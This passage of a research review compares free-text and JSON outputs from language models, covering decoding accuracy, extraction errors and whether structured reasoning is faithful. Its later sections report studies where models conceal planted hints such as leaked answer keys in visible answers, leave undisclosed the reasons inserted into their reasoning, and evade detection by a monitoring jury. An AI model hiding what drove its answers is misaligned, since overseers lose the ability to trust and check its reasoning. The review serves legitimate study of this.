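The draft helped every model, but some of the benefit came from generating more text. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same 600-token total, Qwen2.5 1.5B's gain on MATH shrank from 23 points to 3. The 1-billion-parameter model still gained 9 points with 900 tokens.

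These results conflict with *The Format Tax* on the source of the loss. On MATH, Reddy and colleagues found that requesting JSON lowered their six models' scores by only 0.2 to 5.2 points, while enforcing it lowered them by another 9.4 to 27.6. They conclude that the decoder causes most of the loss.

The second pass gives a reason to doubt this. Across the four models analysed, between 16% and 27% of correct drafts turned into wrong final answers. Copying a finished answer requires no reasoning, so part of the measured loss probably comes from how the models wrote the JSON or how the researchers scored it. Mathematical notation is a plausible cause. MATH answers often contain LaTeX commands such as `\frac`, which a program can misread because JSON gives the backslash a special meaning.

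The San Diego researchers had a related problem when a scoring program missed correct answers surrounded by markup. The average loss on MATH was 10.1 points when the program scored the answers, but 6.6 when a judge model did. Reddy and colleagues' results show less damage on GSM8K, whose answers are plain numbers. For their three largest models, enforced JSON scored between 4.7 points below and 4.1 points above requested JSON, though this comparison also counts malformed outputs as wrong, which favours enforcement.

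The schemas also differed. Reddy and colleagues required a list of steps, which may encourage shorter reasoning than one open text field. How much of the loss the decoder causes therefore seems to depend on the schema, the model and the scoring, and neither study establishes this for JSON in general.

### Calls, tokens and delay

| Method | Calls | Added cost | Control the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
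| Two-pass generation | 2 | Roughly double the tokens | None beyond ordinary access |
| Draft, then enforced JSON | 2 | 13–46% more time than enforced JSON in one pass | Constrained decoding in the second call |
| CRANE | 1 | 1–24 tokens more than chain-of-thought for formulas, 61–376 more for formal logic | Each token's probabilities |
| Switch at a trigger | 1 | 10–20 tokens and about 0.5–1.5 seconds | The decoding software |

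The switching methods usually add the least overhead, but they suit developers who run their own models, since many commercial services don't provide the access these methods need. The time figures depend heavily on the software. In Reddy and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5 7B on 500 MATH problems, free text took 0.15 minutes, enforced JSON 1.57 and the draft method 1.78. In that setup, most of the added time came with the constraint rather than the second call.

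The second call can also use a smaller model. When a 7-billion-parameter model drafted the answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model converted it to JSON, the pair scored about 91% on GSM8K, compared with 86.4% for a single 14-billion-parameter model with enforced JSON.

### What is left to compare in reasoning models

A reasoning model thinks in free form before it writes the first JSON field, so it already does much of what these methods try to achieve. The San Diego researchers found little sign that the format affected this reasoning. Its length depended mainly on the question, and at most 3% of its sentences mentioned anything related to formats. The researchers also found near-zero penalties, and Yuan and colleagues reported a similar finding for o3. These results suggest that a small schema does little harm to a reasoning model on problems with short answers.

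Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that enforcing JSON lowers accuracy even when the constraint starts after the reasoning phase. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It scored 63.2% on MATH with a free-text answer, but 51.2% when the software enforced JSON after the reasoning phase. With the draft method it scored 62.6%, but there a different model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, wrote the JSON. The reasoning model may have been bad at writing JSON, which would explain both the drop and the higher score when another model wrote it.

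CRANE also tested reasoning models, including QwQ-32B, but with a 600-token limit. Their outputs averaged fewer than 300 tokens, so these models probably never used the long reasoning they were trained for.

All four papers tested small or inexpensive models, and none used task-specific queries, so they don't show whether a schema like ARQ's helps a reasoning model. It might, since visible reasoning beat a built-in reasoning phase alone in both Lin's classification test and Anthropic's airline test.

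The questions could also help even if the model doesn't answer them in JSON fields. The pizza shop's schema is part of the prompt, so a reasoning model can reason about "did_i_already_offer_the_deal" before it writes any JSON. A researcher could test whether writing the answers in the output adds anything by giving one group of runs the full schema and another group the same questions in the prompt, with only a "reply" field to fill in.

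## Valid output and correct output in extraction and classification

Many developers want JSON for tasks that need little reasoning, such as copying an amount out of a document or choosing a label from a list. An output can fail such a task because a program can't read it, due to broken syntax or a missing required field, or because it is readable but contains a wrong value. Constrained decoding nearly eliminates unreadable outputs, but it can increase the number that are readable and wrong.

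### The two error rates in 100 invented cases

Suppose the pizza shop has a model record the number of pizzas in each of 100 customer messages. These invented results compare a format instruction with constrained decoding:

| Outcome | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Readable and right | 60 | 62 |
| Readable but wrong | 20 | 38 |
| Unreadable, though a person would find the right number | 12 | 0 |
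| Unreadable and wrong | 8 | 0 |

Enforcement removes all 20 unreadable outputs and gives the shop two more correct orders, but it nearly doubles the number of wrong orders that reach the kitchen. A program can detect an unreadable output and ask the model again, but it can't detect that an order for six pizzas should have been for two.

Eight of the 18 extra wrong orders could come from outputs that were already wrong but that the program used to discard. The other ten are a real loss in accuracy, because the number of correct answers, including those only a person could read, fell from 72 to 62.

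*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a right answer turning into a wrong one. A model is about to write "89,000", but a JSON number can't contain a comma. The software blocks the comma and the model writes a zero in its place, producing 890000, which is valid JSON but ten times too large.

The number of unreadable outputs also depends on the parser. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), none of GPT-4o's outputs under one prompt counted as valid JSON, because the model wrapped each object in Markdown code fences. A more tolerant parser recovered the answers, and 95.7% were right.

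### Models with fewer than 3 billion parameters

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured both kinds of error on three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model received 1,000 short synthetic problems, such as two-step arithmetic and true-or-false logic. One prompt only requested JSON. In the other condition, the software enforced a schema with a single answer field. The published rates fill in the same four rows:

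| Outcome, % of 3,000 outputs | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Readable and right | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Readable but wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Unreadable but right | 7.7 | 0 |
| Unreadable and wrong | 30.8 | 0 |

The share of outputs that were readable but wrong rose by 39 points, but about 31 of those points could come from replies that were already wrong. The share of right answers fell by 8.7 points, and the share of outputs that were both readable and right barely changed.

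Arithmetic accounts for much of the loss. When JSON was requested but not enforced, 32.2% of the arithmetic answers were right, but only 3.3% were both right and in valid JSON. Valid replies were therefore right about 10% of the time, compared with about 43% for invalid ones. The models may have worked through the problems in text outside the required format, which an enforced answer-only schema prevents. A smaller test of four models fits this explanation. In that test, 26.8% of outputs were readable and right with the answer-only schema, 36.5% when the schema also had a field for reasons, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before formatting the answer.

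The effect of enforcing JSON varied by model. SmolLM2, which did poorly when the prompt only requested JSON, became more accurate with enforcement. With Qwen2.5 3B, which is slightly larger than the models in the main test, enforcement reduced the share of answers that were both readable and correct from 39.0% to 23.7%.

Ray had Qwen2.5 1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries by copying the date, time, duration, attendee and topic into fields, a task that requires almost no reasoning. Every output was valid whether or not the software enforced the schema, but accuracy fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. All 104 failures under enforcement included a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

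Errors so concentrated in one field suggest a problem with how this model and software handled one number, rather than a general inability to extract facts under a schema. The schema accepted any whole number from 1 upwards. An upper limit of 120 would have blocked 180, though the model might then have written another wrong value. Ray tested the calendar task on only one model, so the size of the loss may differ on others. But in this test, a developer who checked only that the output was valid would have missed a failure in half the entries.

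### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Five were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and six were instruction-tuned, meaning that developers had trained them further to follow requests. One task was SQuAD, in which a model answers a question from a passage. The models answered in free text or in an enforced JSON object with one "answer" field, after nine worked examples. These are the percentages of outputs that contained the correct answer:

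| Model family | Base, free text | Base, JSON | Tuned, free text | Tuned, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 | 59.6 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek | 75.9 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4 | 58.1 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 72.0 | 38.0 | 59.4 | 50.6 |
| Phi-3 | – | – | 72.8 | 63.2 |

All six tuned models did worse in JSON. Schall and de Melo suggest that enforcing the format conflicts with the natural-language style tuned models have learned, but gives base models useful guidance. The evidence about base models is weaker than their summary implies, since only two of the five improved. On IFEval, which tests simple formatting rules, again only two of the five base models improved, and all six tuned models got worse.

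The scoring may exaggerate the losses on SQuAD. Outputs could be up to 64 tokens long and passed if they contained the correct answer anywhere, so a free-text reply that copied half the passage could pass, while a short JSON value passed only if the model picked the right words. The study also chose the best prompt separately for each format. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the prompt, the format and the enforcement all changed together.

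The result was the opposite on a second task, writing short biographies. Five of the six tuned models stated a higher proportion of correct facts in JSON than in free text, though they usually stated fewer facts. On three short details (birth year, birthplace and occupation), four of the six scored within three points of their free-text result.

### When enforcement replaces knowledge of the format

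Geng and colleagues found that enforcing the output format produced small gains on the three reasoning tasks from the 2024 dispute. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B for a reasoning field followed by an answer field, and either left the output unconstrained or enforced the format with one of four software packages.

| Software | Last letters | Shuffled objects | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 52.6 | 80.1 |
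| XGrammar | 51.2 | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama.cpp | 52.0 | 52.6 | 82.4 |
| Outlines | 53.3 | 53.0 | 81.6 |
| Guidance | 54.0 | 55.9 | 83.8 |

No package lowered a score, which is good evidence that the decoder doesn't impose a large penalty when the prompt already describes the format. The scores are weaker evidence of a benefit. Most of the last-letter scores are consistent with a set of 150 questions, and in a set that size Guidance's lead over no enforcement would be five answers. The published scores also don't separate readable from unreadable outputs, so the gains could come from repaired formatting. The project that makes Guidance, the package that scored best, also hosts the benchmark.

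*JSONSchemaBench*, a collection of about 10,000 real schemas, shows that enforcing a schema doesn't always produce valid output. On schemas with 100 to 500 fields, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced valid output for 13% without enforcement and 41% with the Guidance package. Some packages rejected schemas they didn't support or ran out of time. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of these schemas, but all its outputs for those were valid. These figures are for software from around the end of 2024.

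The gains can be much larger when a model doesn't know the required notation. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025) had 13 models translate 204 logic problems and 1,000 arithmetic problems into formulas inside a JSON object, with zero, two or five worked examples in the prompt. A separate program solved the formulas, so the models only had to state each problem correctly.

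Without examples, enforcement improved accuracy on the logic problems for all 13 models. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, went from 23% to 51% as the share of its outputs that the solver could run rose from 41% to 90%. On arithmetic, the effect depended on the examples:

| Model, arithmetic problems | Examples | Runnable, requested → enforced | Correct, requested → enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0% → 99% | 0% → 27% |
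| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 76% → 100% | 30% → 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 93% → 99% | 44% → 39% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 | 95% → 99% | 57% → 38% |

Llama's first row is like the invented pizza orders, but more extreme. Enforcement made almost every output runnable, but nearly three quarters of the runnable outputs gave a wrong answer. A developer would still prefer 27% correct answers to none. Qwen2.5 14B had little to gain because it had already learned the notation from two examples, and enforcement lowered its score by 19 points. With 1,000 problems, chance can't plausibly explain so large a drop.

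Raspanti and colleagues attribute such losses to blocked tokens, which distort a model's probabilities. The grammar itself may also have been too narrow. For example, it allowed no minus sign before a number and required a space on either side of every operator, so a model that would normally write a correct formula differently had to write it in a less familiar form. *BenchCLAMP* (2022), an earlier study of translation into formal notation, attributed its losses to grammars that left out some right answers. It also found that enforcement helped by 2.7% on average when models had little training data for the task and by less than 1% when they had plenty.

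*Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (2024) found a similar pattern with short answers. Enforcing the answer format generally raised scores when models had no training on the task and lowered them after training. Enforcement thus seems to help most when the model hasn't learned the format. This could explain why results for older and smaller models often conflict, since a few examples or a clearer prompt can remove most of the benefit.

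### Extracting information from documents

For extraction, the choice of output format can matter even without enforcement. *Lost in Formatting* (Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, 2026) reports more than 280 experiments with models fine-tuned for extraction, across several datasets and output formats that could hold the same information. In some cases, changing only the format shifted F1 by more than 40%. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. The best format depended on the model family and the dataset. Developers therefore can't assume that JSON is a neutral choice, or that fine-tuning will make the format irrelevant.

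Equivalent formats can produce different scores. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (2024) tested models on extracting tasks, methods and other details from scientific papers as either JSON or YAML, a format that uses indentation instead of braces. Scores differed by about 16 points between the two formats for Gemma and Mistral, while ChatGPT and Llama were fairly robust. In YAML, Gemma and Mistral often invented keys such as "Task_1" and "Task_2" instead of listing several values under "Task", so even correct information could end up under the wrong key.

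The same problem appeared in a test on real documents. AI4RA's *Structured-output ablation* (2026) used 28 award notices from the US National Science Foundation and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The schema had 41 fields, 12 of them required. The model processed each notice five times in each of three modes, with the same prompt and the same scanned text:

| Mode | Outputs a program could parse | Matched the schema exactly | Matched, ignoring extra top-level fields | Median time |
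|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON requested | 140 of 140 | 0% | 55.7% | 66.9 s |
| JSON mode | 140 of 140 | 0% | 57.1% | 62.7 s |
| Schema enforced | 138 of 140 | 100% | 100% | 63.5 s |

(The last row's percentages cover the 138 outputs that the program could parse.)

JSON mode did not help here because the model already wrote valid JSON, and the problem was the field names. In 138 of 140 outputs in JSON mode, the model wrote "total_intended_award_amount" where the schema had "total_intended_amount", so a program looking for the amount would not have found it. Enforcing the schema fixed this with no visible slowdown, whereas in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, enforcement made small models 3.6 to 8.2 times slower on grade-school math.

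The test strongly supports enforcing a schema when another program needs exact field names, but it overstates the advantage over a good prompt. AI4RA lists a prompt that spells out those names as a follow-up experiment and estimates that it could close roughly half of the gap between 55.7% and 100%. Both failures occurred on one long notice, where the model reached its 16,384-token limit. Doubling the limit removed these failures but led to nine timeouts, and fewer runs succeeded overall.

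AI4RA also didn't check whether the extracted values were right. If the model had confused the amount intended with the amount paid so far, the output would still have matched the schema. For this reason, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) argues for measuring whether values are accurate as well as whether outputs comply with the schema. *The Format Tax* found that enforcement made many more outputs valid but slightly lowered accuracy.

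### Why short answers usually suit a schema

Schemas usually suit labels and copied facts better than long derivations. The model can often find a label or fact in a single step, so it loses little if the schema leaves no room for intermediate reasoning. A closed list of labels also removes harmless variation, such as "Positive." for "positive", that a program might count as an error. In a derivation, each field influences what the model writes next, so a poor division into fields can disrupt the argument.

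Tam and colleagues' diagnosis task, where JSON helped all five models, fits this rule. Matching the bank's FAQs is a similar task, and so is filling in many ARQ fields, such as whether a rule applies.

The wording of a closed list of labels can affect accuracy more than whether software enforces the list. Nguyen and colleagues, who defend constrained decoding, had four small Qwen models label film reviews as positive or negative. Restricting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, presumably because the models already used them. When the software instead allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, although the prompt still asked for the original labels.

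Limits on an answer can help more when the model tends to make mistakes in the last step. On the last-letter task with four names, Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then wrote its answer as JSON. Enforcing the JSON alone left its score at 53.6%, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the length limit made it add the missing letter. But the limit couldn't replace the reasoning. When the same model had to put everything in an enforced JSON object on a version with eight names, all its outputs were valid but only about 2% were correct.

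Some evidence contradicts the rule. Schall and de Melo tested models on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers, with and without the opening of a JSON object before them. Invalid output was impossible, so only correctness could change. On MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, the scores of nine of the 11 models changed by less than five points, but the tuned versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3 lost 13 and 12 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the changes ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 16, which is hard to reconcile with the study's description of classification as relatively stable.

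The model couldn't reason before answering in either version of those tests, so a lack of space to reason can't explain the differences. The opening characters of the JSON object may have been enough to change the model's answer. Ray's calendar entries are another exception, since a meeting's length is a very short, factual field.

A schema for short answers also needs a way to give no answer. If a grant notice has no end date but the schema requires one, the model can produce valid output only by inventing a date. Schall and de Melo avoided this on SQuAD by letting the answer field hold "null", JSON's marker for an empty value, when the passage didn't contain the answer.

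## Whether JSON reasoning can be traced and trusted

The claim that JSON makes reasoning traceable can mean that named fields are easier to find, log and check than sentences in a paragraph. It can also mean that the fields show why the model answered as it did, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Finding an error in the record

Like Karov and colleagues, Hegazy and colleagues write that structured reasoning is easier to debug, but neither team tested this.

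It hardly takes an experiment to show that JSON fields make reasoning easier for a program to search. If the pizza shop stores every reply with its fields, a program can list all the conversations in which "did_i_already_offer_the_deal" was false although the assistant had already made the offer. With free text, the program would first have to find the sentence, if any, that addresses that question. It is less obvious that fields help a person reading a single failed conversation.

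Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment on human readers, reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They recruited 129 undergraduates and excluded four who answered unusually fast or slowly. Each student saw ten solutions to grade-school math problems, all in one of four formats. Nine of the ten contained a planted error. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

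| Format | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than ordinary text for judging solutions and finding faulty steps. No two formats differed significantly in time.

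The study did not include JSON. Its code-like format comes closest, because each line gives a name and a value. Compared with ordinary text, the code-like format improved scores for finding the faulty step by 14 points, but the interactive text, which kept its sentences, improved them by 13. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from features the interactive formats shared, such as colour-coding, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the solution.

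JSON might still help indirectly. To build the displays, the researchers had one model tag the facts, steps and calculations in each solution, and a second model turn the tagged version into an interface. A developer could likewise build a clearer display from JSON fields.

The scores for judging solutions are hard to interpret, because a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group. The rates for finding the faulty step are more informative. The paper also reports the same test statistic for judgements, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying error, although it gives separate figures for the comparisons between pairs of formats.

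Programs can also miss errors in reasoning that they can read in full. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models check analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Human reviewers had marked 34 of the analyses as incorrect, but the jury agreed on only four of them.

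In one case, the jury wrongly accepted a claim that hidden end-of-text markers would make a program reserve too little memory. The functions that measure the text and those that copy it stop at the same marker, so this could not happen. A human expert with the same materials agreed with the reviewers much more often than the jury did, so the materials were not the main problem. The jury made these mistakes even though it used separate fields for whether a flaw existed, its type, and whether an attacker could exploit it. A stricter version of the jury, which had to quote code as evidence, accepted almost none of the analyses.

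The jury read free text, so the study doesn't show whether JSON would have helped. No one appears to have compared how well people or programs find errors in JSON and in prose with the same content.

### Planting a hint

Even a perfect search of a model's written reasoning can find only the errors that appear there. To test whether the reasoning includes what influenced an answer, researchers add a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If the reasoning discusses only the subject matter, it has left out something that determined the answer.

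In a 2025 Anthropic study of reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the rate of mentioning some kinds of hint was as low as 25%, according to Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and searched the reasoning phase and the visible answer separately. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested:

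| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning phase and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning phase only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which models mentioned the hint only in the reasoning phase ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Models usually acknowledged the hint openly when it was a professor's opinion, but often did not mention a leaked answer key in the visible answer.

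These figures are approximate. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "source", which can miss a paraphrase or pick up an unrelated use of the word. Some of the wrong answers may have been the model's own mistakes rather than effects of the hint, and a short visible answer may omit the hint because it contains no explanation. In another study, Young found that the choice of scoring method alone could change measured faithfulness by up to 30 points. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study of the same 12 models, found no consistent link between the length of the reasoning and its faithfulness.

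### Altering a step

Hint tests reveal omissions in the written reasoning. Researchers test whether the written steps affect the answer by changing a step and seeing what the model does next. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that Gemma 2 9B had solved correctly, altered one step of the solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the alteration, point out the mistake, or follow it to a wrong answer.

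| Test | Original accuracy | Followed the altered step to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| School and professional subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model thus depended more on its written steps when the task was harder for it. Jia and Mu changed numbers or operators in the math problems and inserted false arguments in the others, but this difference doesn't explain the pattern. When they changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, the model followed the error in 64.5% of cases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly concluded that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

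It is harder to tell whether a model ignored an altered step or noticed the mistake and corrected it. The judge model classified between 4% and 89% of these cases as ignoring the step, depending on its instructions. The distinction matters because a model that corrects a step has at least taken it into account.

Removing a step is a weaker test than altering one. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that, on 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. A model can often fill the gap from the remaining steps, so this result doesn't show that the reasoning was useless. The same paper found that Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on mathematics rose by 94 points when it wrote out its reasoning, although only 1% of the individual steps were necessary.

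### Alteration tests on checklists and JSON

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test of structured fields, and it cites ARQ as an example of the approach it examines. It uses tasks in which the fields fully determine the answer. In one, a model marks eight statements about a student's chemistry answer as true or false, and the grade is the number marked true. One model marked seven as true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one "True" to "False" and had the model write the grade again, it wrote 6, as it should if it uses the checklist.

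They tested 12 open-weight models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The other tasks were checking a claim through sub-questions, checking a statement against a table through a written query, and predicting a program's output by tracing its variables. Averaging the published scores gives these rates at which the final answer matched the fields:

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both |
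|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Statements about tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Program traces | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the drop from the first column to the last, which they put at around 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. This overstates the problem because the last column requires two successes, so a model that always used its checklist but sometimes miscounted would also show a drop. Comparing the first two columns is fairer, and by that measure agreement fell by 5 to 16 points on three tasks and rose by 19 on the fourth.

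The results behind these averages vary widely. In chemistry grading, Qwen3 32B's grades matched the checklist about equally often before and after the edit (85% and 86%). In program tracing, the match rate for the much larger Qwen3 235B fell from 74% to 17%. A model can hardly get the grade right without adding up the checklist, but a strong model can predict what a short program returns directly from the code. As with free text, fields seem to affect the answer most when the model needs them to reach it.

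Models followed errors that the researchers had introduced more often than corrections to faulty fields, which is discouraging for developers who hope to repair a wrong field and let the model continue. Firmer instructions did not reliably help. Telling Qwen3 8B to treat the fields as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" raised its score for matching them both before and after the edit from 52% to 63% on grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

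Disregarding an edited field may be reasonable, because the student's answer was still in the prompt and contradicted the wrong mark. Even so, if the checklist doesn't support the model's grade, it no longer explains that grade.

Their fields were plain text. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, ran a similar test on reasoning in JSON. Their models write each quantity and operation as a separate object. For the number of slices in three pizzas, a simplified version would be:

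```json
[
  {"id": "pizzas", "type": "const", "value": 3},
  {"id": "slices_each", "type": "const", "value": 8},
  {"id": "total", "type": "op", "op": "*", "inputs": ["pizzas", "slices_each"]}
]
```

A program can run this and get 24. In the faithfulness test, the model also stated its own answer after the JSON. The researchers checked whether it matched the program's result both before and after an edit.

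With only examples in the prompt as guidance, four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters gave a stated answer that matched the answer from their JSON in about 2% of cases on two sets of math problems and 29% on logic problems. After training that rewarded this agreement, the rates rose to 48% and 40% on the math sets and 52% on the logic problems. The format alone therefore did little to make these small models use their written steps on math problems.

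On another set of math problems, the rate was zero even after training. The researchers took GSM8K problems and redefined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division so that the original answers were wrong. Qwen3 4B's JSON gave the right result under the new rules for 44.3% of problems, but its stated answer was right for only 0.2%. In 42.0% of cases, it stated the original problem's answer. The model often wrote a correct solution and then gave an answer it had apparently memorised.

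Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured faithfulness without editing, on steps with labelled parts for the subgoal, the reasoning and the result. They estimated how much each step depends on earlier ones and divided this into two amounts:

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

*D*₂ is the dependence on earlier steps that logically support the current one, and *D*₁ is any further dependence on other earlier steps. For example, if the shop's "should_i_offer_it_now" depended on the field about self-pickup, that would add to *D*₁. The measure was only weakly or inconsistently linked to answer accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. The measure covers only dependence between steps, so it would not detect the direct influence of a hint in the prompt.

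None of these three studies compared the faithfulness of structured fields and free text. No one appears to have published a planted-hint test on JSON fields either. A fixed schema might do worse than prose in such a test because it may have no field for the hint. For example, if a customer claimed that the manager had approved a second deal, the model might believe it, but none of the shop's queries would give it a place to record that.

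### Editing the shop's first field

The shop could run an alteration test on its own schema. In the original conversation, the assistant has already offered the deal, so the output begins:

```json
{
  "did_i_already_offer_the_deal": true,
  "should_i_offer_it_now": false,
```

The developer changes the first value to "false", deletes everything after it and has the model write the rest again. The conversation stays the same.

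| New value of "should_i_offer_it_now" | New reply | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| true | Offers the deal | The edited field affected the decision and the reply |
| false | Doesn't offer it | The model relied on the conversation and disregarded the edit |
| true | Doesn't offer it | The edit affected the next field, but the reply didn't follow that field |
| false | Offers the deal | The reply contradicts the field that should explain it |

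The developer should regenerate many replies with each value of the first field and compare how often they contain the offer:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{offer} \mid \text{false}) - P(\text{offer} \mid \text{true})$$

If 60 of 100 replies offered the deal after "false" and 2 of 100 did after "true", the effect would be 58 percentage points. Rewording a field without changing its meaning would be a useful control, since any edit might change the output.

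A large effect would show that the field can change the reply, but not why the model wrote "true". It also wouldn't prove that the original reply depended on the field, because the conversation and the field originally agreed and either could have been enough to produce that reply. A small effect would be ambiguous too, since it is sensible for a model to rely on the conversation over a false field. A fairer test would use a conversation in which it is unclear whether the assistant made the offer.

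### Fields that software acts on

The uncertainty shrinks when software reads a field and acts on it. Suppose the shop writes the reply in a separate call and includes the rule about the deal only if "should_i_offer_it_now" is true. The field then determines whether the second call receives the rule, however the model arrived at the value. Parlant works this way when it drops a guideline the assistant has already followed.

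In such a system, the log accurately records what the software did. If the assistant fails to mention the deal to a new customer, a developer can see that the field was false, so the software left the rule out. But the log doesn't show why the model wrote "false". The model could also see the deal elsewhere in the conversation and offer it even when the software has left the rule out.

Somov and colleagues tested a related arrangement with eight models, in which the model passed its checklist, query or trace to a tool that computed the answer. They compared how often the answer agreed with the structure before an edit and how often it agreed both before and after. In most cases, the gap between the two fell below three points. On fact-checking, where the gap had been as high as 63 points, it was at most three for every model. The model now only had to copy the edited fields, which is easier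 than drawing a conclusion from them. If ordinary code reads the fields directly, the model doesn't even need to copy them. A developer could likewise run the JSON calculations in the pizza example and ignore the model's stated answer.

Structured output has the advantage that software can reliably act on a value in a named field, which it can't do when the value is in the middle of a paragraph. But this advantage applies only to the fields the software uses. A model could reason in free text and then fill in a single "should_i_offer_it_now" field, and the software would have the same control.

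### When the decision comes before the JSON

In a reasoning model, the JSON fields may record a decision the model already made in its hidden reasoning. If the shop's model concludes there that it shouldn't repeat the deal, it can then write "true", "false" and a suitable reply, which agree because they all follow from that reasoning. An edit to the first field would contradict both the hidden reasoning and the conversation, so the model might ignore the edit even if its hidden reasoning was faithful.

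A proper test would therefore have to change the hidden reasoning too. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) did this, though not with JSON fields. The researchers inserted false reasons into the reasoning phase, for example that the model should leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. They then checked whether the model disclosed these reasons. As the title indicates, the insertions affected the outputs, but the models did not disclose them.

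The checklist study offers no direct evidence here, because Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. Young's results suggest that JSON reasoning fields are likely to omit what influenced an answer, since they are part of the visible output. When GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning phase in 93% of cases, but in none of its 819 visible answers. Using a field to ask the model directly what influenced its decision might reduce these omissions, but Young did not test this.

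Developers often can't compare the JSON fields with the hidden reasoning, because some providers release only a summary of it. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may remove signs of doubt and changes of mind, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

But the fields sometimes do more than report reasoning the model has already done. In Lin's classification test, adding a visible reasoning field made Sonnet 4.6 more accurate, even though its reasoning phase was already on.
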